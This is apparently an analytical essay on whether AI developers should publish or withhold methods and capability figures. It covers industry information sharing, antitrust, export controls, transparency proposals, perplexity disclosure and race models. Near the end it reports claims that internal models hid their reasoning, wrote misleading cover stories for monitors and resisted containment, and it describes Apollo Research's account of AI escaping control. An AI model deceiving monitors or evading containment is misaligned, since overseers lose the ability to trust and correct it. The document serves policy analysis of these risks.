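One objection is that people who defied their peers have often done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with access to them presumably opposed the leak. Bostrom and colleagues replied that successful dissent may be more memorable than failed dissent. They also suggested that the vote could include people outside the group with access, who might have supported Ellsberg. Similarly, a vote among AI companies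 would leave out nearly everyone their decision affects, as well as any developer that had stopped working on a method because it seemed too dangerous.

### Private sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

AI companies come closest to pooling evidence through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the industry set up in 2023. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a US House subcommittee that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists as vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A vulnerability might be a new way to get round a model's safeguards, and a capability of concern might be skill at hacking or at helping someone make a biological weapon.

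The members had worked with their lawyers for about a year to define the agreement's scope, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have since exchanged information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also began sharing ways to detect distillation, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a commentary that cites Bloomberg.

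These descriptions don't commit members to withhold their methods from the public, but the agreement makes it easier to withhold dangerous details, because a company can warn others about a jailbreak without publishing instructions for it. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment, suggests that companies could use the same channel to share safety research that their lawyers or press officers wouldn't let them publish. It also notes that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

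Private sharing is worse than publication for everyone outside the group. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Musk's SpaceXAI also train powerful models, but none was among the six members. University researchers can't build on safety work they never see. So private channels are best for details that would help attackers, but they are a poor substitute for publishing safety techniques in general.

### Journals and conferences

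Journals can act together to stop authors from submitting a dangerous paper to one journal after another until one accepts it. If ten journals each have a 10% chance of accepting the paper, an author who tries them all has a 65% chance of getting it published. Some people thought two studies from the early 2000s could help make biological weapons. Afterwards, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for such information and to take outside advice on them. The agreement wasn't legally binding, but Bostrom and colleagues thought it may have helped.

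A similar rule would have much less effect in AI. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began asking authors in 2020 to discuss the possible harms of their work, and its reviewers can refer papers for an ethics review. But authors can post a rejected paper online the same day, and companies often publish on their own websites without submitting to anyone. A conference can still affect what academics work on, because their careers depend on its approval.

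### Company agreements and competition law

Companies could agree to withhold certain methods, but competition law makes this risky, as they found when they discussed slowing down. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to coordinate on the pace of development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google.

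Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs argue the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Similarly, a company may normally keep its own methods secret, but when rivals agree to keep theirs secret, a court can ask whether they are restricting competition.

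Lawyers disagree about how a court would judge a safety agreement. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements between rivals to reduce output. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, who thought the companies had trapped themselves by talking about slowing down. He said they could have proposed joint safety protocols instead, with slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful.

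The companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division considered existing law sufficient but offered to meet any company with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that real safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

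Officials have a precedent for allowing some cooperation. In 2014 the two agencies stated that companies were unlikely to break competition law by sharing technical information about cyber threats, such as the signs of a known attack. The statement doesn't clearly cover agreements about the pace of development, model capabilities or release dates. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have several routes to joint safety work. The matter was still contested in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asked contributors whether coordinated slowdowns need special legal protection.

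US law therefore seems to let companies pool evidence about danger, as long as each then makes its own decision. In the example above, pooling evidence this way is also the most effective method, provided the companies are trying to serve the common good. If they publish or withhold mainly for profit, better evidence about danger may not change what they do, and only a binding agreement or a law would.

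### The cartel objection and proposed safeguards

Critics of joint restriction say that leading companies would use it to protect themselves. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being a duopoly and called the exemption request a pretext for a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse.

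If the leading developers shared methods only with each other, smaller developers would fall further behind, so the worry about competition is reasonable. But Bostrom argues that the final stage is safer when fewer developers are close to the lead, so the same gap may both harm competition and improve safety. An outside observer couldn't tell from the size of the gap which of these the companies intended.

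European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars, according to Clubic. AI companies could similarly agree on how little to disclose about their models' failures, and then none could win customers by being more honest. Google DeepMind reportedly held back papers on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If AI companies agreed to hold back such papers about one another's models, customers would lose an important source of criticism.

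As safeguards, Mondaq recommends that companies define a collaboration narrowly, exchange as little commercially sensitive information as possible, and keep making their own decisions. It also recommends that they set rules on who may take part and consider whether the arrangement shuts anyone out. The Justice Department can review a planned collaboration and tell the companies whether it expects to challenge it.

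A narrow secrecy agreement might cover only detailed methods for defeating safeguards and expire after a year unless an outside body renewed it. Companies could publish the categories of information they were withholding without revealing the information itself. They would also have to give safety information to qualified developers who weren't members, because otherwise the agreement would make those developers' models more dangerous.

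### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can impose a restriction that companies couldn't lawfully agree on among themselves. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

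Officials were apparently worried that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

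Commerce gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets Commerce inform a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

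Officials call such a notice an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department regularly sends them to companies that sell chips or chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. This one applied to every foreigner, although the second ground concerns only certain countries.

It's also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users get answers but never see the model's weights, architecture or source code. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software wasn't an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access. Commerce could argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But under its own rules,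 a technology isn't released just because someone could extract it.

Four members of Congress also questioned whether Commerce had followed the required consultation process, and asked whether open-weight models that anyone could still download had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that no other agency had conducted a review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

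An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Three days later Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos controls, and on 30 June it withdrew the order. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying his department had reassessed the risk of the models reaching the wrong users. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look proactively for security risks. So the order's stated legal ground was fairly weak.

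The order restricted access to models on Anthropic's servers but did not directly affect what Anthropic published about its methods. Export rules exempt software that is already widely available, so the Commerce Department can more easily restrict a company that keeps control of its model than one that has released the weights to everyone. This could give a developer that fears such orders a reason to release its weights, which is presumably the opposite of what officials wanted.

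### Licences and agreements between governments

A licensing law could set the same conditions for every developer in a country. The United States has only parts of such a system. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary process for companies and the government to cooperate on releases, and OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a limited launch later that month. Mayer Brown suggested that the Commerce Department could publish technical criteria for the models it is concerned about, so that developers would know in advance which ones need a licence.

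The US government has dropped its one general export category for model weights. The Biden administration created the category in January 2025, the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule behind it, and a new rule formally removed it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule also tightened controls on chips in data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. These controls may limit what a foreign developer can do with a method, but they don't stop the developer from learning it.

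Neither of the two political agreements of September 2026 appears to settle what developers may publish. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Four days earlier, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China. Governments could use the channel to tell each other about failures, but any joint limit on publishing methods would need a separate agreement.

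### Verification and those who stay outside

Anyone can see that a company has published a paper or a set of weights, but it's much harder to verify that it hasn't quietly given a method to a partner, or that an engineer hasn't taken the method to a new job. A rival that later uses the method can say it rediscovered it, and that may well be true. Secrecy makes other checks difficult too. Xataka (2026) notes that outsiders can't audit what they can't access, and that Google itself had published the test results for its restricted Gemini 4 Argon.

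Companies would have trouble even agreeing on which methods to withhold. A developer can't ask its rivals to withhold a particular method without revealing to some of them that it exists. Companies could agree on broad categories in advance, but AI methods are so general that a category wide enough to cover the dangerous ones would also cover a lot of harmless research.

Some developers and governments have little reason to join a joint restriction on openness. A company that uses open weights to win customers from the leaders would give up much of its strategy. A government whose companies have fallen behind benefits from other countries' publications, and can lose that advantage by supporting a restriction. Bostrom and colleagues observed that national laws can move the unilateralist's curse to the level of countries, since the country with the most favourable view of a technology is the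 most likely to allow it.

Suppose four American companies each have a 10% chance of publishing a method, and one foreign company has a 50% chance. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is 67%. If the four American companies all keep an agreement to withhold it, the chance falls only to 50%.

They could gain more by persuading the foreign company to join, but they would have to offer it something worth as much as its openness, such as access to computing power or a share of the profits. Bostrom and colleagues considered a similar case, in which four nations agree to obey a majority vote on a risky project and a fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Excluding the fifth nation from the vote may be fair, but it wouldn't stop that nation from going ahead.

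## Arguments for more openness as systems approach transformative capability

Developers who stop sharing their work, alone or together, are trying to keep powerful methods from spreading. But some people think powerful AI is most dangerous when only a few people have it, so they want developers to share more as capability grows. Others would let developers keep their methods and weights private, but want them to disclose what they are building, how capable it is and what could go wrong. Someone can therefore oppose open weights for powerful models and still want much more transparency.

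### Giving everyone powerful models

Musk argued for wide access in the December 2015 interview that Scott Alexander attacked. He said the best defence against the misuse of AI was to let as many people as possible have it, because then no small group would have powers that everyone else lacked.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, argued against proposals to license the development of powerful models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He said that under licensing a few companies and governments would have the complete models, while everyone else would get whatever limited service those companies chose to offer. This inequality matters more as models improve, so he thought licensing could produce the concentrated power that people feared from AI. He preferred to regulate how people use AI.

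His worry is more concrete now than it was in 2023. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that staff at the two companies have debated whether to stop releasing their most capable models and use them only internally. Under one version of this idea, the companies would sell products for science, mathematics and business but keep the frontier models internal. Neither company has announced such a policy (Infobae, *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes*, 2026). If they adopted it, only a small number of their employees could use the frontier models directly.

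The usual reply to Musk and Howard is that wide access also helps attackers. If OpenAI had released the weights of GPT-6 Astra as soon as it finished the model, software makers would have had to fix the flaws in their products before criminals anywhere could find and exploit them.

Wide access also makes it harder to pause. An agreement to stop using a dangerous model is less likely to hold as more people have it, because any one of them can decide to keep using it (the unilateralist's curse). Once anyone can download the model, nobody knows everyone who would have to agree.

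Releasing weights may also spread power less than Howard hoped, because large models need a lot of hardware. A company with 10,000 times as much computing power as a university can run about 10,000 times as many copies of the same model, and can use them to develop a better one. The university could still study the model and use it without needing permission, but it would remain far weaker than the company.

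Wide access is a reasonable defence against harms that come from one owner having too much power, such as a government using AI to control its citizens, but a bad defence against harms that any single owner could cause, such as an engineered disease. The case for openness therefore depends largely on which danger is worse.

### Kantrowitz on secrecy that lasts too long

The physicist Niels Bohr called openness the best weapon of a democracy. In *The Weapon of Openness*, Kantrowitz (1989) tried to explain why this might be true even of military technology. He defined openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions, so his essay supports transparency more directly than it supports giving everyone the technology.

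Kantrowitz's main argument is that secrecy makes some mistakes harder for organisations to correct. Anyone can correct an ordinary error without embarrassing a powerful person, but powerful people want to keep a "cherished" error for reasons of money, politics or prestige. In open science, outsiders can attack a cherished error at conferences and in journals. In a secret project, the dispute becomes an internal political fight, which the more powerful side wins. People also learn to use secrecy to hide waste and advance their careers, and the habit spreads as they see colleagues get away with it.

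Kantrowitz accepted that secrecy can work well in a short emergency, because it takes time to damage an organisation's judgement. He thought wartime research in the 1940s succeeded partly because the organisations were new and their recruits still had the habits of open science. His view is close to the plan of starting open and closing later, but it adds a time limit. OpenAI stopped publishing its methods in March 2023, and by December 2026 it had withheld them for about as long as the United States fought in the Second World War. If Kantrowitz was right, a developer that closes years before the critical period may reach it with worse judgement than it started with.

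Kantrowitz gave little evidence that secret organisations keep getting worse, and he admitted that researchers, himself included, are biased towards openness. His best example is cryptography. The NSA objected to open research on codes because a few mathematicians might reveal techniques that other countries' secret agencies would miss. He asked why America's own secret agency wouldn't miss them too. But after about two decades of secrecy, the NSA already knew of differential cryptanalysis, a code-breaking method that academics published only much later.

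Companies also develop products in secret all the time, and many do it well. One reason may be that customers soon tell a company if its product doesn't work. Customers can't judge nearly as easily whether a model is safe, so the argument about cherished errors is more convincing for safety than for capability.

Kantrowitz would have kept some information secret. For example, if a missile defence system had to distinguish warheads from decoys, he would have kept the design of each decoy secret. But he wanted people with no access to the secret programme to do unclassified research on the underlying science, so that the public could judge whether the defence was feasible. He named AI among the technologies that would require much more openness. A similar approach to AI would fund independent safety researchers who never see a developer's training methods, although they would need access to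 capable models.

### What outsiders would learn

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that AI companies had a lot of non-public information about their systems' capabilities, safeguards and risks, but only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024) reported that broad confidentiality agreements also kept staff from raising concerns.

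That October Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, and Dean Ball, a policy researcher more wary of regulation, proposed a remedy in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They wanted developers to:

- tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, including in a model they haven't released;
- publish the goals and behaviour they are trying to train into their models;
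- publish their arguments for why a model is safe, along with the risks they know of;
- protect employees who report dangers.

A developer could do all of this without publishing weights or a training recipe, though announcing a new capability would give rivals a hint.

Kokotajlo went further in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He thought a company might automate much of its own research and build AGI before the public knew. A small group inside the company would then have to decide whether the system was trustworthy, without help from most of the people who study that question. The executives in charge of the system could also take power without anyone outside seeing it coming. Kokotajlo was therefore arguing for disclosure from the same fear of concentrated power that Howard had used to argue for wide access.

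*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, examined how AI companies use their own models internally. Most safety rules take effect when a company releases a model, but the company can use it for months before then, including to build the next one. The report described how an AI doing research could escape human control without anyone noticing, and a company could become extremely powerful out of public view. It recommended that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, control which staff and systems can use a model and for what purpose, and share selected information with governments.

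Events in 2026 support part of this concern. Mills notes that the models behind the July attack on Hugging Face were unreleased. Her sources also said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. In some internal tests, the sources said, these models were difficult or impossible to contain. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

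These accounts are anonymous and include no figures, so outsiders can't tell how often the deception happened or whether the companies have fixed it. This uncertainty is a reason for disclosure. International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* quotes Representative Greg Casar as saying that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees.

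### OpenAI's "Perplexity and Intelligence"

On 22 November 2026, two days before the Axios report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "Perplexity and Intelligence". It included a measure of how well each of OpenAI's main models since GPT-3.5 had learned to predict text, which frontier developers normally keep secret.

The measure applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. To test the model, researchers give it text that they kept out of the training data. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the researchers note the probability, p, that it gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens:

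log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would score 0, so lower is better. The table converts OpenAI's scores into the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with the score |
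|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, which could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to solve long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | A future range where it expects further transformative capabilities |

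These small differences multiply over a long text. A model at 0.76 gives the actual wording of a 100-token passage about three million times (e^15) the probability that a model at 0.91 does.

Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Rivals learned how good OpenAI's models were at prediction and how fast they were improving, but not how OpenAI had trained them. The public learned that pretraining had sped up steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributed the speed-up mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though AI had already contributed to the design of the latest models.

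Pachocki expected that contribution to grow. Mathematicians at OpenAI had watched one model solve problem after problem that they had thought about for years, and he believed AI could produce similarly rapid improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027. He doubted that work on safety and monitoring would keep up.

He therefore proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs check a model's written reasoning. He also wanted shared standards for testing such models and challenging developers' safety arguments to be in place by the time anyone first used the models, including internally.

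The proposal doesn't set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS. It also doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

### Whether perplexity could support a limit

Perplexity leaves out everything a developer does after pretraining. Zvi observed that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later training, including the reinforcement learning behind o1. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score might therefore have allowed o1 and GPT-5. A limit on perplexity alone would also encourage developers to put more effort into later training.

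Scores from different companies are hard to compare because each company cuts text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 90, their scores are 0.90 and 1.00. Dividing the error by the length of the text in bytes, as Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested, would solve this problem, but it wouldn't remove differences in the models' training data.

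OpenAI used its own internal code as the test text and, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, kept it as a fixed snapshot. Because the text is private, rivals can't easily train their models on it, but outsiders can't repeat the test either. Zvi reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI admitted the test text was fairly small.

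It's also unclear what a given improvement means. Some of any text is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it is 0.60, the drop from 0.99 to 0.91 removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of what remained. Pachocki accepted that small gains near the lowest possible score could mean large jumps in ability, and that nobody had known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be based on an informed guess about where the danger begins.

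Despite these problems, the figures are useful for following one company's progress. Microsoft was soon able to publish a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model because it had access to OpenAI's test text and used the same tokens. Zvi called on Anthropic to publish its own figures, but noted that it had just gone public and was in a quiet period until 14 December, during which new disclosures could expose it to lawsuits. Securities law may therefore delay information about the product's safety.

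### Who controls what evaluators publish

A developer that publishes its own figures chooses which ones to publish. Outside evaluators could correct for this if they were free to report what they found. In September 2026, Dario Amodei said that evaluators working inside AI companies should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later.

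On 13 October Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two sources said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, though Anthropic's position appeared to have changed with some evaluators by 8 October. The companies worried that evaluators might pass trade secrets to rivals, and they discussed having staff watch the evaluators work and barring them from working at two companies at once.

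Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. A contract that Reuters saw barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

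Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping training methods secret, since an evaluator who learns them could help a competitor. But secret information can also be relevant to safety. For example, knowing how much reinforcement learning went into a model might help explain why it cheats on tests, and might also help a rival reproduce it. If the company decides what is confidential, readers of a redacted report may know that something is missing but not whether it would change the conclusion.

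Evaluators may also hold back without being told to. When METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits, investigated the Hugging Face attack, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI removed non-public information from their report. The evaluators said that nothing else important to their conclusions was cut, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that while drafting and editing, they had considered that a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents.

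Employees' contact with evaluators has also become contentious. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whichever account is right, remaining staff may become more reluctant to talk to evaluators. More than 200 researchers signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

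### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 makes some disclosure mandatory. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, and a report when they deploy a new frontier model. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which addresses some of Apollo Research's concerns. The law protects employees who report such dangers.

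New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee those developers.

The public sees only part of the information these laws require from developers. California's summaries on internal use go to the state, and developers may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, though they must explain what kind of information they removed. California's law counts some deception by a model as an incident, but not deception in a test designed to elicit it. Kokotajlo and Ball proposed requiring developers to announce when an unreleased model has gained a major new capability, but neither state requires this.

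### When knowing more about rivals makes a race worse

The main objection to disclosing capabilities comes from the race model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. They examined the effect of a smaller lead and also compared what happens when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the model's formulas. Enmity is how much a team minds losing. The capability range, µ, is how widely the teams' abilities can differ, compared with the most a team can gain by giving up all safety.

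| Enmity | Capability range | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance, where a team doesn't know even its own capability, is safest in every row of the table. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers can't return to it now that OpenAI, for example, can measure its progress precisely.

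The realistic choice is between the last two columns, and which is safer depends on the conditions. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low, so a dangerous winner is likely only if every team is weak. When both capabilities are public, even a very strong leader takes risks if its rival is nearly as strong. Disclosure therefore raises the danger when capability matters a lot compared with cutting corners, as in the rows where µ is 2, but lowers it when enmity is moderate and cutting corners matters more, as in the third row.

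In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled a similar race between states for a dangerous military technology. They found that revealing capabilities makes states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but harder if they discover they are close. Real people may not behave exactly as either model predicts. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants took more risks when they were behind, so news of a large gap could make the trailing side more reckless even as it lets the leader relax.

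Developers already know a good deal about one another from released models, and the leading American companies are very close in capability. Publishing figures for unreleased models could still show rivals an unexpected gap, or an unexpected lack of one. The objection therefore applies to OpenAI's perplexity scores, but much less to incident reports, safety arguments or the goals a developer trains into its models, which reveal little about who is ahead.

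Disclosure could also reduce enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. In the second row, publishing capabilities raises the risk from 33% to 42% if enmity stays at 1, but the risk falls below 33% if publishing also brings enmity below about 0.76. Pachocki's essay was partly an attempt to reduce enmity through disclosure, since he offered the figures as a first step towards an agreement.

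### Telling only selected overseers

A developer could give its capability figures to a regulator or evaluator that keeps them from rivals. In the model, each team would still know only its own capability, so disclosure wouldn't make a close race worse. It would make the race safer only if the overseer could act on the information. Requiring both teams to keep their safeguards, for example, would remove the temptation to cut them. If the overseer could only read reports, the risk would stay at 33% in the second row and at 56% in the third, where full publication would have been better.

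If an overseer announced only large gaps between developers, the developers would soon work out that silence means a close race. Leaks would have a similar effect, and companies' fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals suggests that they take the risk of leaks seriously.

Selected overseers also do little to reduce concentrated power, because they add only a few officials to the small group with inside knowledge. When the White House was considering having intelligence officials review new models, Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight, and that a working group designed with the companies wouldn't be independent. She also noted that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector, so a regulator has trouble finding people who can judge what a developer tells it. Kantrowitz had warned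 that people with access to secrets come to depend on that access for their own power, and overseers could become dependent in the same way.

It therefore makes sense to divide the information. Developers could publish incidents, safety arguments and training goals, and give exact capability figures to an overseer with the power to halt development. They could also publish those figures after a delay. If OpenAI released each perplexity score six months late, the public could follow the trend, while rivals would learn only how well its models had performed six months earlier. But if AI does bring rapid improvements in pretraining in 2027, figures that are six months old could omit the jump that the public most needed to know about.
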